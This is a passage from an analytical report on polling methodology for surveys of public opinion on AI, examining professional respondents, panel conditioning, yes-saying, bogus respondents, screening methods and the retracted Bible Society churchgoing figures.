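Older studies were also fairly reassuring. Matthijsse, De Leeuw and Hox (2015), in *Internet panels, professional respondents, and data quality*, analysed 19 Dutch panels that together covered 90% of the country's online market research respondents. They grouped people statistically by similar patterns of answers and found four types, ranging from professional to altruistic. They concluded that the professionals were not a great threat to data quality. Hillygus and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the same Dutch data, from 2006, in which professionals made up 17% of the sample. These professionals differed from other respondents in some ways, but not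 after the analysts adjusted for gender, income and how urban an area people lived in.

Zhang, Antoun and colleagues (2019), in *Professional Respondents in Opt-in Online Panels*, found that professionals could give better answers than novices. They used four US surveys from 2008 to 2011, each with about 2,400 people from opt-in panels, and sorted respondents into professionals, average members and novices. Professionals were the oldest group and the most likely to say they had joined for the money, but novices were the most likely to give poor answers. Professionals may take more care because they want to keep earning from surveys and don't want to be removed from the panel.

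Both the Dutch and the American study relied on people's own accounts of their survey-taking. If some professionals passed themselves off as casual members, the groups were partly mixed, and the measured differences between them were smaller than the real ones. The browsing study doesn't have this problem and also found only modest differences in quality, which makes the older results easier to believe.

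Potloc reports that the spread of answers varied with the number of surveys people had attempted that day on 90% of the questions it analysed, even among respondents who passed its quality checks (Potloc, *Meet the super-respondent*). This does not necessarily mean the answers were worse, since people who attempt many surveys in a day may be older or poorer, or spend more time at home.

### Repeated attempts at the same questionnaire

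The most worrying result in the browsing study is about people who try to take a questionnaire twice. Many survey platforms give each questionnaire its own web address, so the researchers could see when someone returned to one. They ignored returns within an hour and consecutive visits to the same address, to avoid counting people who had clicked a link twice or come back to finish.

At least one questionnaire had drawn a repeat attempt from 15.3% of YouGov members, 26.7% of Facebook recruits and 71.5% of Lucid respondents. When the researchers counted only returns made at least a day later, the Lucid figure was still 68.2%. Professionals, defined here as people who spent more than half their browsing time on survey sites, were far more likely to try again. On YouGov, 69.2% of professionals had tried, compared with 8.2% of other members.

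These percentages overstate how often duplicates affect any single survey, because people who take hundreds of questionnaires have more chances to repeat one. The average respondent tried to repeat 2.2% of their questionnaires in the YouGov sample, 5.0% in the Facebook sample and 6.9% in the Lucid sample. Many surveys block second attempts, and the researchers couldn't see which ones succeeded. They also couldn't include YouGov's own questionnaires, which run on its private platform, so the results don't measure duplicates in a YouGov poll on AI. Duplicates are a greater risk in a marketplace poll, because the same person can receive the same survey through two suppliers.

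### What this means for AI polls

None of these studies asked what professionals think about AI, and the evidence supports two competing predictions.

One view is that professionals make little difference. They resemble other panel members in most respects that researchers have checked, and their answers are about as stable. Hillygus and colleagues cite an analysis in which members of two or more panels differed significantly from other respondents on only 4.6% of 3,054 survey items, about what chance alone would produce. The weakness of this argument is that politics and demographics are poor guides to opinion on AI, as the Sentience Institute found when it compared Prolific and Ipsos respondents.

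The other prediction is that professional respondents see AI more favourably because they have much more contact with it. They spend long hours online, and AI can help them answer surveys. TechRound reports a survey of around 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used AI tools to answer at least some survey questions. Since heavy users of AI are the most optimistic about it, a sample with too many professionals should look too optimistic, as Prolific samples do.

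But people who join panels may be unusually active online whether or not they become professionals. *Who are the online panelists* (Legleye, Chauvet and colleagues, 2025) used a 2022 survey by the French national statistics office, which drew a random sample from a register of nearly every home in France. Of 14,892 respondents, 1.8% belonged to an online panel and another 3.7% had done so in the past. Compared with other internet users of similar age, education and income who went online about as often, these people were 31% more likely to use social networks and 61% more likely to express political opinions online. The survey had no questions about AI, but people who use the internet in more ways would probably also try chatbots sooner.

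People who had joined a panel only for the money were no different in these respects from other panel members. This is weak evidence against the idea that professionals are the main source of the problem, because the study had only 712 past and present panel members, and joining for the money isn't the same as taking hundreds of surveys.

Professionals might make a sample more typical of the public. In the 2010 YouGov survey, 89% of people who belonged to one panel said they had voted, compared with 74% of those who belonged to three or more. National turnout was about 45%, so both groups were more politically engaged than the public, but people on three or more panels were closer to it. Hillygus and colleagues suspect that professionals take any survey that pays, while other people choose surveys on subjects they care about.

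The same could happen in surveys about AI. If casual members joined the study in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* because its recruitment notice mentioned generative AI, and professionals joined for the fee, removing the professionals would have made the sample even less typical.

How far professionals can move a result depends on how many there are and how different their views are:

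shift in the result = share of professionals × (result among professionals − result among other respondents)

If professionals were 20 points more favourable to AI than other people on the same panel, they would raise the overall figure by 0.3 points in the Facebook sample, 1.5 in the YouGov sample and 7 in the Lucid sample, based on the browsing study's lowest estimates of how common they are. Under the broadest definition of a professional, they would raise it by 2.4, 3.3 and 14 points respectively.

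Professional respondents could therefore badly skew a marketplace poll, but probably not a YouGov poll. To produce the gap of seven or eight points between YouGov and the probability-based panels on the pace of AI, professionals making up 16.6% of the sample would have to be more than 40 points more likely than other members to say "too fast".

Settling the question would require a survey about AI linked to its respondents' browsing records. Researchers could count visits to survey sites and to chatbots separately, and compare professional respondents with other members of the same panel. They could then repeat the comparison among people who use AI equally often, to see whether AI use explains any difference.

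This is feasible. *Who are the users of ChatGPT?* (2023) linked people's use of ChatGPT to their browsing histories, and the GESIS panel already has both web tracking and questions about AI. Researchers could also compare panel members recruited through advertisements with those from the random ALLBUS sample.

A cheaper version would repeat NORC's 2022 survey of AmeriSpeak and opt-in respondents with a few AI questions added. If professionals and casual members of the opt-in panels agreed with each other about AI but not with AmeriSpeak, the bias would come from who joins, and limiting the number of surveys each member can take wouldn't help. If only the professionals differed, a monthly limit would remove much of the bias.

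## Does taking many surveys change what people say about AI?

Members of randomly recruited panels take far fewer surveys than the professional respondents on Prolific or Lucid, but far more than most of the public. When Pew studied panel conditioning, it recruited its members to take about two surveys a month (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021, *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*). Members who had joined in 2014 had taken an average of 58 surveys by October 2020. If taking surveys changes what people think about AI, or how they report it, a panel that starts out typical of the public could become less so. No published experiment seems to have tested this for attitudes to AI, so the evidence has to come from surveys on other subjects.

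### How earlier questions can change later answers

Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2022) summarise a review by Struminskaya and Bosnjak that traces conditioning to three causes. People reflect on the topic, try to look good, and take mental shortcuts to save effort. These causes can push answers about AI in different directions.

A survey question can make people think or read about a subject they had ignored. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) examines this idea, known as the cognitive stimulus hypothesis. Survey questions can also change what people do. *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, a dissertation by Halpern-Manners (2013), describes a 1973 study in which interviewing people about voting more than doubled their chances of voting, according to precinct records. Later researchers disputed such findings or failed to repeat them. With AI, the effect would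 depend on what people did after the survey. Reading news about job losses and security breaches would probably make them more concerned. Trying a chatbot because a survey had mentioned it might make them less concerned, since frequent users are the most optimistic.

Repeated questions can also turn a vague opinion into a firm one. Someone with no real view of AI will still answer, usually by drawing on general values, and may then settle into that answer. Pew's main AI question lets people say they are equally excited and concerned, and some people would leave this middle group as their opinions became firmer. Because more people lean towards concern than towards excitement, the "more concerned" share would rise more than the "more excited" share, even if nobody had become more worried.

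Experienced panel members may give fewer "don't know" answers, because they have formed a view or because they feel they are expected to have one. NORC designed a 2021 study of its AmeriSpeak panel partly to see whether members give fewer such answers, and more extreme ones, the longer they serve. Amaya and colleagues cite earlier comparisons of newer and longer-serving AmeriSpeak members that found minimal differences. A fall in "not sure" answers would raise the share who say AI is moving too fast, and probably also the much smaller share who say it is moving too slowly.

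People may learn which answers bring follow-up questions and start avoiding them. The US government's monthly employment survey interviews each person eight times, and people report more unemployment in their first interview. In September 1995, the unemployment rate among first-time respondents was 8.6% higher than in the whole sample, equivalent to 5.4% rather than 5%. Halpern-Manners suspects that some people stop saying they are unemployed because it leads to questions about their job search. But Stephanie Eckman's *panel conditioning*, a summary of research with Ruben Bach, reports that answers to a government survey of household spending improved in later rounds. In an AI survey, avoiding follow-up questions would mostly reduce reported chatbot use, since users often have to answer more questions. It would lower stated concern only if the pollster asked concerned people to explain why.

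People can become franker as they come to trust a survey. Halpern-Manners asked KnowledgePanel members about two of four kinds of misbehaviour, then asked about all four a month later. Those who had already answered the question about theft were 12% more likely to admit to having ever stolen something. Few people would have started stealing within a month, so they must have become more honest or remembered more. In other research, people reported less drug and alcohol use after earlier questions about it, perhaps out of embarrassment. Opinions on AI are less sensitive than theft. Frankness would raise stated concern if people had been hiding their concern to avoid looking old-fashioned, and lower it if they had been hiding their enthusiasm.

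### Separating conditioning from attrition and real change

Suppose the share of panel members who are concerned about AI rises from 40% to 50% over two years. The public may have become more worried, the least worried members may have quit, or taking the surveys may have changed members' answers. Researchers have three main ways to tell these explanations apart.

The most reliable way to test whether taking surveys changes what people say about AI is to choose at random who gets the earlier questions. Both groups live through the same events, and random selection makes them alike at the start, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the questions. The groups can still become different if the questions drive some people away, so researchers check whether both lose members at the same rate.

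Pollsters can also ask new recruits and long-standing members the same questions at the same time. Real change affects both groups equally, but the long-standing members are the ones who didn't quit, so they may differ from the recruits in other ways. Halpern-Manners addressed this problem in the General Social Survey, a large US survey that since 2006 has interviewed the same people up to three times, two years apart. He compared the 2008 answers of 1,536 people who had started in 2006 with those of 1,581 newcomers who answered again in 2010, so everyone in the comparison had stayed for at least two interviews.

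The two groups differed significantly on 35 of 297 questions, when chance alone would produce about 15. Ten of those differences remained significant after a correction for the large number of tests. On 19 questions that neither group had seen before 2008, the groups did not differ significantly after the same correction. This contrast is good evidence that the earlier interview caused at least some of the differences.

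Outside records can show whether people changed their behaviour or only their reports of it. The literature review in *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) describes a German employment panel whose unemployed members increasingly said they were taking part in government job programmes, and employment records confirmed these reports. Records of chatbot use could be used in the same way to check what people say about their AI use, but no such records exist for their opinions.

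### Pew's 2021 study

Amaya and colleagues used all three methods on Pew's panel. They chose the measures that Pew's staff thought most vulnerable to conditioning: how often people follow government affairs, follow the news and discuss politics, and whether they identify with a major party, are registered to vote, and vote.

In November 2019, Pew gave the whole panel a survey about news, then split the respondents at random into two groups. For the next 11 months, it asked 1,000 of them no further questions about news and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys on the subject. Both groups and a batch of new recruits then took the same news survey, which Pew dates to August 2020.

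The heavily surveyed group reported following politics less than the group Pew had spared from repeated questioning, the opposite of what would be expected if the questions had made people more interested. In the heavily surveyed group, 50% said they followed government and public affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of the spared group. Answers about following the news showed a similar gap. The two groups of existing members did not differ significantly in how often they discussed politics, but new recruits reported discussing it more often than the spared group (24% against 18%), which suggests that this change happens soon after joining. Party identification and voter registration showed no significant differences overall.

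Joining the panel made no significant difference to how often people aged 18 to 49 said they followed government affairs, but people aged 50 and over said they followed them less often after joining.

For the second test, Pew looked at several points between 2014 and 2020 and compared people who had joined the panel in different years. If interest in politics grew with each survey, people who had been on the panel longer should have been more interested. This was not the pattern in August 2020, when the share following government affairs most of the time was 55% among people who had joined in 2014, 54% for 2015 and 2017, 51% for 2018 and 2019, and 60% for the newest members.

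| Measure | Comparisons between cohorts | Significant differences | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following government affairs | 35 | 6 | about 2 |
| Following the news | 32 | 3 | about 2 |
| Discussing politics | 35 | 9 | about 2 |
| Identifying with a major party | 20 | 0 | 1 |

The last column assumes the usual 5% significance threshold. Because the differences formed no consistent pattern, Pew attributes them mostly to differences in who was in each cohort. Nine differences on discussing politics are more than chance would normally produce, but the comparisons overlap, so one unusual cohort can create several of them.

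The exception was voter registration, which was consistently lower among new recruits than among older cohorts. In October 2018, for example, 76% of that year's recruits were registered, compared with 79% of those from 2015 and 2017 and 82% of those from 2014. Pew estimates the effect at 4 to 7 points and thinks joining the panel reminds some people to register.

For the third test, Pew looked up members' turnout in two commercial voter files covering elections from 2012 to 2018. In 2014, 68% of the people who had just joined the panel voted, compared with 62% to 64% of those who would join later. No such gap appeared in 2016 or 2018, so Pew concluded that there was no compelling evidence of an effect. The 2014 gap is consistent with conditioning, but it would be odd for conditioning to raise turnout in that election and not in the next two.

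### Frank answers or tired ones?

Pew thinks the lower figures reflect more honest answers. It thinks new members exaggerate how closely they follow the news because they want to look like good citizens, and stop once they trust the pollster. Amaya and colleagues accept that members could instead be tired, and so rushing or trying to shorten the survey. They consider this less likely because Pew's panel members can rarely shorten a survey by choosing a particular answer.

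That argument addresses one form of fatigue but not rushing. Pew also decided in advance to treat increases as harmful and decreases as probable improvements, so a fall in reported news-following could hardly count against the panel. Without an outside record of how much news people follow, the experiment can't show whether 57% or 50% is closer to the truth. Browsing records could settle the question. If heavily surveyed members visit as many news sites as the others but report less interest, only their reports have changed.

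The frankness explanation is even harder to apply to AI, because it isn't obvious which answer people would be ashamed to give. A seven-point shift would be a problem for an AI poll whatever the cause.

Pew's finding of no harm also has limits. With 1,000 people in the spared group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about five points or more, even if all of them answered the final survey, so it could have missed smaller increases in political interest. The result for party identification is reassuring, with no differences in 20 comparisons, but most Americans settled on a party long before a pollster asked, and far fewer have a settled view on how fast AI should develop.

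### A subject that was new to everyone

Cornesse and colleagues ran an experiment on a subject closer to AI in this respect. The German Internet Panel, which recruits at random, normally surveys its members every two months. When the pandemic began in March 2020, the researchers invited 5,598 randomly chosen members to an extra weekly survey about COVID-19 for 16 weeks. The other 799 continued as before. The researchers ran 112 tests comparing the two groups' answers to the regular surveys over the next year and a half.

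Only five differences remained after corrections for the number of tests and for members' demographic traits. Four of these were on questions about COVID-19. The extra surveys made people more concerned about the pandemic in general (by 0.22 points on a four-point scale) but less likely to feel personally threatened by it (by 0.81 points on an 11-point scale). People who took the extra surveys also thought they were less likely to catch the virus, and were more in favour of giving Germany's federal states more power in a pandemic.

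The effects were small and went in opposite directions. If attitudes to AI respond similarly, repeated surveys would raise concern about what AI will do to society and lower people's fear for their own jobs. Pew's question about AI in daily life is closer to general concern, so conditioning might slightly raise the concern people report.

Before the corrections, 21 of the 112 tests showed a difference. The share was 36% for questions that mentioned COVID-19, 21% for questions borrowed from the weekly surveys, and 11% for the rest. Chance would produce about 5% in each group, so there is probably some real effect that grows the more closely a question matches the extra surveys.

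The experiment is less conclusive about AI for two reasons. First, the members who got no extra surveys were not new to surveys either, since even the most recent recruits had received at least ten regular invitations. The experiment therefore measures the effect of extra surveys, not the effect of joining a panel. Second, none of the five differences appeared during the 16 weeks or in the first regular survey afterwards, when conditioning should be strongest. Most of the five came from questions asked only once, so the researchers could not check whether the differences would recur.

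### Which topics are most affected

Researchers disagree about how serious conditioning is. In *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (the 2012 article, not the later dissertation of the same title), Warren and Halpern-Manners argue that social scientists should worry about it more. Cornesse and colleagues suspect that journals are less interested in studies that find nothing, which would make conditioning look more common than it is. Halpern-Manners, by contrast, argues that many studies use weak designs and that the few with random assignment all found substantial effects. But those few looked at narrow subjects such as drug use and voting, and the broader German experiment found little effect.

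There is more agreement about knowledge questions. *Moderators of Panel Conditioning in Sensitive Questions* (Burgard, Kasten and Bosnjak, 2019), an early analysis of many pooled studies, found stronger effects on these questions than on any other kind, while most other factors made little difference. In the General Social Survey, 65.6% of people in their second interview correctly answered whether antibiotics kill viruses, compared with 59.4% of newcomers. Second-time respondents also did four to five points better on radioactivity, plate tectonics and electrons. Any one of these gaps could be chance, but all four are in the same direction. A quiz about how AI works would therefore be poorly suited to repeated use on a panel.

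Halpern-Manners expects attitudes to be most open to change when people hold them weakly but care about the subject. Someone who finds a topic trivial won't think about it after the survey. His own results don't fit this theory neatly. When the General Social Survey asked about public assistance for Black Americans, 53.5% of people on their second interview said the current level was about right, compared with 43.6% of newcomers. If repeated interviews had hardened attitudes, fewer people would have chosen this middle answer.

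According to Halpern-Manners, studies usually find conditioning when two surveys are a month or less apart, disagree when the gap is between a month and a year, and rarely find it beyond a year. Cornesse and colleagues note that the effect on admitting to theft and drunk driving appeared after one month but not after one year.

### Asking twice in the same survey

The shortest gap between repeated questions is within a single questionnaire, where researchers often ask people's opinion, show them some information and then ask again. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested whether asking the earlier question changes the result. They ran six well-known experiments on 13,163 people from AmeriSpeak, Prolific and Lucid, and randomly assigned them to answer either only afterwards or both before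 and afterwards.

One experiment asked about genetically modified organisms, a technology that many people have only vague views on. Some respondents read that these organisms could prevent blindness, and others read that their health effects were uncertain. Among AmeriSpeak members, the gap in support between the two groups was 16.2 points on a 100-point scale when respondents gave their opinion only after reading, and 12.9 points when they had also given it beforehand.

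Across the six experiments and three samples, the effect was weaker with the earlier question in 16 of 18 comparisons and stronger in the other two. Only five of the 16 reductions were statistically significant. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most experiments because it makes the estimates much more precise.

The likely reason is that people stick to what they have just said. An AI survey that asks about regulation, presents an argument and asks again will therefore tend to understate how persuasive the argument is. The same could happen in a panel that asks for opinions before and after a major event, such as an accident with an AI system. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, warn that a panel would understate the event's effect if people repeated their earlier answers. This is more likely when the surveys are a week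 apart than a year apart, because more people will remember what they said.

### Which AI surveys are most exposed

When Pew first asked its question about excitement and concern in November 2021, it explained that AI programs are "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do". It dropped this explanation from later surveys. By February 2026, about half of American adults used chatbots and 24% used them every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Many people once had to form their first opinion about AI while answering a survey, but surveys are now one influence among many. Conditioning should therefore have been a bigger problem for early AI trackers than it is today.

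If Halpern-Manners is right that people must also care about a subject before a survey can change their minds, the risk of panel conditioning may have been highest in 2023, when many people had heard of ChatGPT and worried about it but had not yet decided what they thought. Opinion on narrower topics is probably still at this stage. Few people have a firm view on whether AI systems could have feelings or which agency should test them, so asking a panel about these topics repeatedly could create the opinions the survey is meant to measure.

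Small panels asked only about AI, at short intervals, face the greatest risk of conditioning. *From Creepiness to Delegation* (Ehrhardt) describes a US panel whose members were asked about their favourite AI model about every two months from late 2024 to mid-2025. The panel shrank from 1,007 people to 434 by the sixth round. The remaining members' first answers would show whether attrition had skewed the results, but ruling out conditioning would also require first-time respondents.

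Opt-in panels have a different problem, because the pollster doesn't know what other surveys people have taken. Jordan and colleagues found that the median respondent had taken 2 surveys in the past month on AmeriSpeak, 15 on Lucid and 30 on Prolific. If one survey in 20 were about AI (an invented figure), the typical Prolific member would answer about 18 AI surveys a year and the typical AmeriSpeak member about one. A researcher who recruits on Prolific for a single survey may think there is no panel conditioning, even though the respondents have already answered similar questions for many other researchers. This could contribute to the gap in AI attitudes between Prolific users and Pew's members, but nobody has measured whether it does.

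### Could conditioning explain Pew's AI trend?

Concern about AI has risen sharply on Pew's panel since 2021. The table combines overall results from Pew Research Center (2026) with results by age group from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Survey | More excited | Equally | More concerned | More concerned, 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
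| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Panel conditioning is a poor explanation for the rise in concern about AI. If the question had alarmed people the first time they answered it, concern should have jumped between 2021 and 2022, but it rose by only one point. If the effect had built up with each survey, concern should have kept rising after 2023, but nearly all the increase came in the roughly seven months from December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT.

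The jump also doesn't look like the result of vague opinions becoming firmer. That should have shrunk the "equally" group and made both sides grow. The "equally" group did shrink by 10 points between those two surveys, but the excited group also shrank, from 15% to 10%.

Conditioning also doesn't easily explain the differences by age. Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. To produce both changes, conditioning would have to raise concern in the younger group and lower it in the older one. It would also need a slightly larger effect on the younger group, whose members have generally had fewer chances to answer the question. A 21-year-old in June 2026, for example, can't have joined the panel before 2022.

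The 14-point rise is also too large for panel conditioning to explain. It is twice the gap that six extra news surveys produced in Pew's 2021 study, and by the summer of 2023 no panel member could have answered this question more than three times.

Conditioning could still have shifted Pew's figures by a few points, so the true level of concern might be 49% or 55% instead of 52%. An error that stays about the same size cancels out when comparing one year with another, and Pew helps keep it stable by adding new recruits to its panel about once a year. The lack of change since 2023 is a little less certain, because members who repeat their old answers would hide a small real change. This effect probably isn't large, since the surveys were at least seven months apart and people aged 50 to 64 clearly changed their answers.

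The share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while the share who were not sure fell from 16% to 14%. The drop in "not sure" answers can therefore explain at most two of the seven points.

### How to test it directly

Pew could test for panel conditioning on AI questions by repeating its news experiment with a larger control group. It would pick members at random and give half of them a short set of AI questions every month for six months. The other half would get equally long surveys on a subject such as sport, so that both groups had the same amount of survey practice. In the seventh month, everyone would take the same AI survey.

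The spared group must not answer any AI questions at the start, because that would condition them too. Pew could use data it already has on its members, such as age, education and internet use, to check that the groups remained comparable.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect Pew wants to detect. For a gap of five points on a question where about half of people say yes, the standard formula is:

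people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point gap. The 0.5 × 0.5 measures how much answers vary when opinion is evenly split, and the 2 accounts for random error in both groups.

Weighting raises the number of people needed, because a sample with unequal weights is less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. Gottfried and colleagues report a margin of error of 1.6 points for Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.37 points. Squaring the ratio of the two gives 1.36, so Pew would need about 36% more people, or roughly 2,140 per group. If a fifth of them didn't reach the final survey, Pew would have to start with about 2,680 per group, or 5,360 in all. It invited 5,854 members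 to its February survey, so it could run an experiment of this size.

Detecting a gap of 2.5 points would take about 6,270 people per group before weighting, four times as many as a gap of 5 points.

The pattern of answers would help identify the cause. If the repeatedly surveyed group had fewer people in the middle and more on both sides, their opinions had hardened. If only concern rose, the questions had probably led people to read or think about the risks. Fatigue should lead to faster answers and more skipped questions. Greater frankness should mainly affect answers to questions about sensitive topics, such as using a chatbot for schoolwork.

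A cheaper check would use fresh respondents. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers for its polls, so it doesn't rely on long-standing panel members. If it asked Pew's question in the same week as Pew, a large gap between the results would be a warning sign, although part of the gap could come from using a live interviewer. Pew could avoid this difference in method by comparing its newest recruits with its long-standing members, provided it tracked which recruits later quit.

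## How much do careless, fraudulent and AI-written answers distort the results?

Panel conditioning affects people who are trying to answer truthfully. Some members of opt-in panels aren't trying, and the damage they do depends on how common the opinion is. Suppose 5% of respondents say yes to everything and the rest tell the truth:

measured result = 5% + 95% × true result

Respondents who say yes regardless of their views can make a belief held by 3% of the public appear to be held by nearly 8%, but they raise measured support for a policy only from 75% to 76%. Hardly any of them hold the rare belief, so nearly all their yes answers about it are wrong, whereas most of them would have supported the popular policy anyway.

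People who click at random pull the result of every yes/no question towards 50%, because half of them say yes. This makes rare beliefs look more common and majorities look smaller.

| True share saying yes | 5% say yes to everything | 5% answer at random | 12% say yes to everything | 12% answer at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% | 9% |
| 25% | 29% | 26% | 34% | 28% |
| 75% | 76% | 74% | 78% | 72% |

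Support for AI regulation belongs in the bottom row, and unusual beliefs about AI belong near the top. In the Sentience Institute's 2024 survey, 17% of the Ipsos sample believed that sentient AI already exists, against 11% on Prolific. If 7% of the Ipsos sample had said yes to everything and nobody on Prolific had, the Ipsos figure without them would also be 11%. The two samples differed by nine points on banning sentient AI, and the same 7% would explain less than three of those points. The survey didn't measure yes-saying, but 7% is a realistic figure for some opt-in samples.

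### How common is yes-saying?

Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured the tendency to answer "true" regardless of the claim by randomly showing people either a claim or its opposite. For example, some read that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others that he had not. Without this bias, the share accepting the claim would equal the share rejecting its opposite. If some people answer "true" to everything, the gap between the two shares equals the proportion who do so.

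In August 2025 the gap was about 12 points among 2,193 respondents from Lucid and 5 points among 3,036 from a panel with a better record for data quality. Cheating does not explain all of these gaps, because honest people who are unsure also tend to agree.

The Lucid sample also showed that respondents who said they had a postgraduate degree were the most likely to agree with whatever they read, although decades of research had found the opposite. The pattern disappeared on the better panel, where the company's own records could confirm people's education. Cruz and colleagues conclude that it came from inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom had probably invented their degrees. The pattern was weaker but still present among Lucid respondents who passed every attention check. A marketplace poll could therefore make highly educated people seem to hold odd beliefs about AI because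 some respondents lied about their education.

Randomly recruited panels seem to have much less of this problem. Langer quotes Pape and Price (2026), who found that disengaged respondents were "far less prevalent in probability panels" and that disengagement and question wording had smaller effects there than in opt-in panels.

In the largest recent test of false answers, Pew surveyed 11,114 people through Lucid's marketplace in November 2024 and asked four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no (Mercer 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). Of these respondents, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 9% that they had received money in 2023 from a railroad agency that closed in 1920, 8% that they had served on a rare class of icebreaker, and 6% that they used Fizzypress, a social media site Pew had made up. In all, 18% said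 yes to at least one. On 15 ordinary yes/no questions, 7% said yes to ten or more.

Given the Fizzypress result, some of the AI use that opt-in samples report may be false, particularly for little-known products. If 6% of a sample will claim to use any product they are shown, a chatbot with a true share of 2% will appear to have 8%, and one with 50% will appear to have 53%. But false claims are too rare to explain why 64% of Prolific users said they had talked to a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

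### Choosing the first answer

Many survey questions about AI offer a list of opinions instead of yes and no, and careless respondents tend to pick an answer near the top. Mercer asked whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay in the US legally, and 43% chose "should not" when it came first, compared with 34% when it came second. Across 13 questions with randomised answer order, the average effect was 7 percentage points.

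Randomising the order of the answers removes most of this error. Suppose 9% of the sample always picked the first answer and everyone else answered sincerely. The true figure for "should not" would then be about 37%, and the average of the two versions is 38.5%, about a point too high. Pew randomises the order in its question on excitement and concern about AI.

Even if a poll always listed its answers in the same order, many respondents would have to be careless to badly distort the result for a majority opinion. If "too fast" came first and its true share was 63%, more than a fifth of respondents would have to pick the first answer blindly to produce the 71% in YouGov's May poll.

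Random clicking also can't explain the Prolific sample in which only 19% were more concerned than excited. People who choose at random among three answers pull each answer's share towards 33%, so they could lower Pew's 52% but never push it below 33%.

### Supposed young adults

Bogus respondents who pose as young or Hispanic sometimes reveal themselves through implausible answers. In an experiment described in Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), 12% of respondents who said they were under 30, and 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

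In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". The next month, Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question in the same format, and 3% agreed. The opt-in poll also reported that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion, compared with 23% on Pew's panel.

Yes-saying can explain the first gap but not all of the second. To raise 3% to 20%, about 17.5% of the supposed young adults would have to agree with everything. If all of them had also chosen an anti-abortion answer, opposition would have risen from 23% to about 37%, still 11 points short of the opt-in result. The rest must come from other kinds of false answer, real differences between the young people on the two panels, or some other cause.

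Estimates of rare opinions about violence are vulnerable in the same way. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* reports four experiments with 4,904 people, in which disengaged respondents and ambiguous questions inflated apparent support. Earlier surveys had put that support at between 8% and 40%. A poll on whether attacks on data centers are justified would face both problems, and an opt-in sample could make a tiny minority look much larger than it is.

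### Removing bogus respondents

Mercer compared three ways of removing suspect respondents. The first excluded anyone who said yes to one of the four impossible questions. The second used a commercial service that questions people before the survey starts, and the third kept only people whose names and addresses appeared in a database of registered voters.

| Method | Share of sample removed | Yes to ten or more of 15 questions, after removal | Average effect of answer order, after removal |
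|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Impossible questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Commercial prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Voter database | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Checking respondents against the voter database made the data worse because about half of the sample refused to give a name and address, and those who refused were mostly genuine. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. The impossible questions did well partly because removing people who say yes to absurd questions also removes people who say yes to everything.

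Screening did not always make the results more accurate. Before screening, the survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% in the 2024 election, which Trump had won by about two points. All three screening methods moved the result 3 to 7 points towards Harris, because genuine respondents on the panel leaned towards her and bogus ones had mostly claimed to have voted for Trump. In an earlier Pew study, yes-sayers had mostly claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020, so Mercer suspects that many of them simply name the winner.

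Screening out bogus respondents could also make an AI poll less accurate if they favoured restrictions and the panel had too many AI enthusiasts. Nobody knows which answers bogus respondents prefer when a question about AI isn't a plain yes or no. Pollsters could find out cheaply by adding a few impossible questions to an AI survey and publishing the results with and without the people who fail them.

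### YouGov's withdrawn churchgoing figures

Fraud can also damage polls by companies that carefully manage their own panels. In 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report that used a 2024 YouGov survey. According to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026), the report showed monthly churchgoing rising from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024 among 18- to 24-year-olds, and from 8% to 12% among all adults.

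Surveys with random samples found no such rise. Pew Research Center reports that in the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were Christian churchgoers was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024. NatCen's *No revival in sight* also puts church attendance below its pre-pandemic level. The Bible Society stood by its report until YouGov admitted that the data were flawed, then withdrew it on 26 March 2026.

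When journalists first asked about the 2024 Bible Society study, YouGov's researchers rechecked the data and found nothing wrong. YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* says that a later analysis with better tools found fraudulent respondents in the groups that the survey had emphasised, enough to change the main result by "a few points". YouGov had not applied some of its anti-fraud checks properly in 2024, and Mbakwe reports in *'Frustrating and disappointing': Apology as 'quiet revival' stats found to be flawed* that human error had left them switched off.

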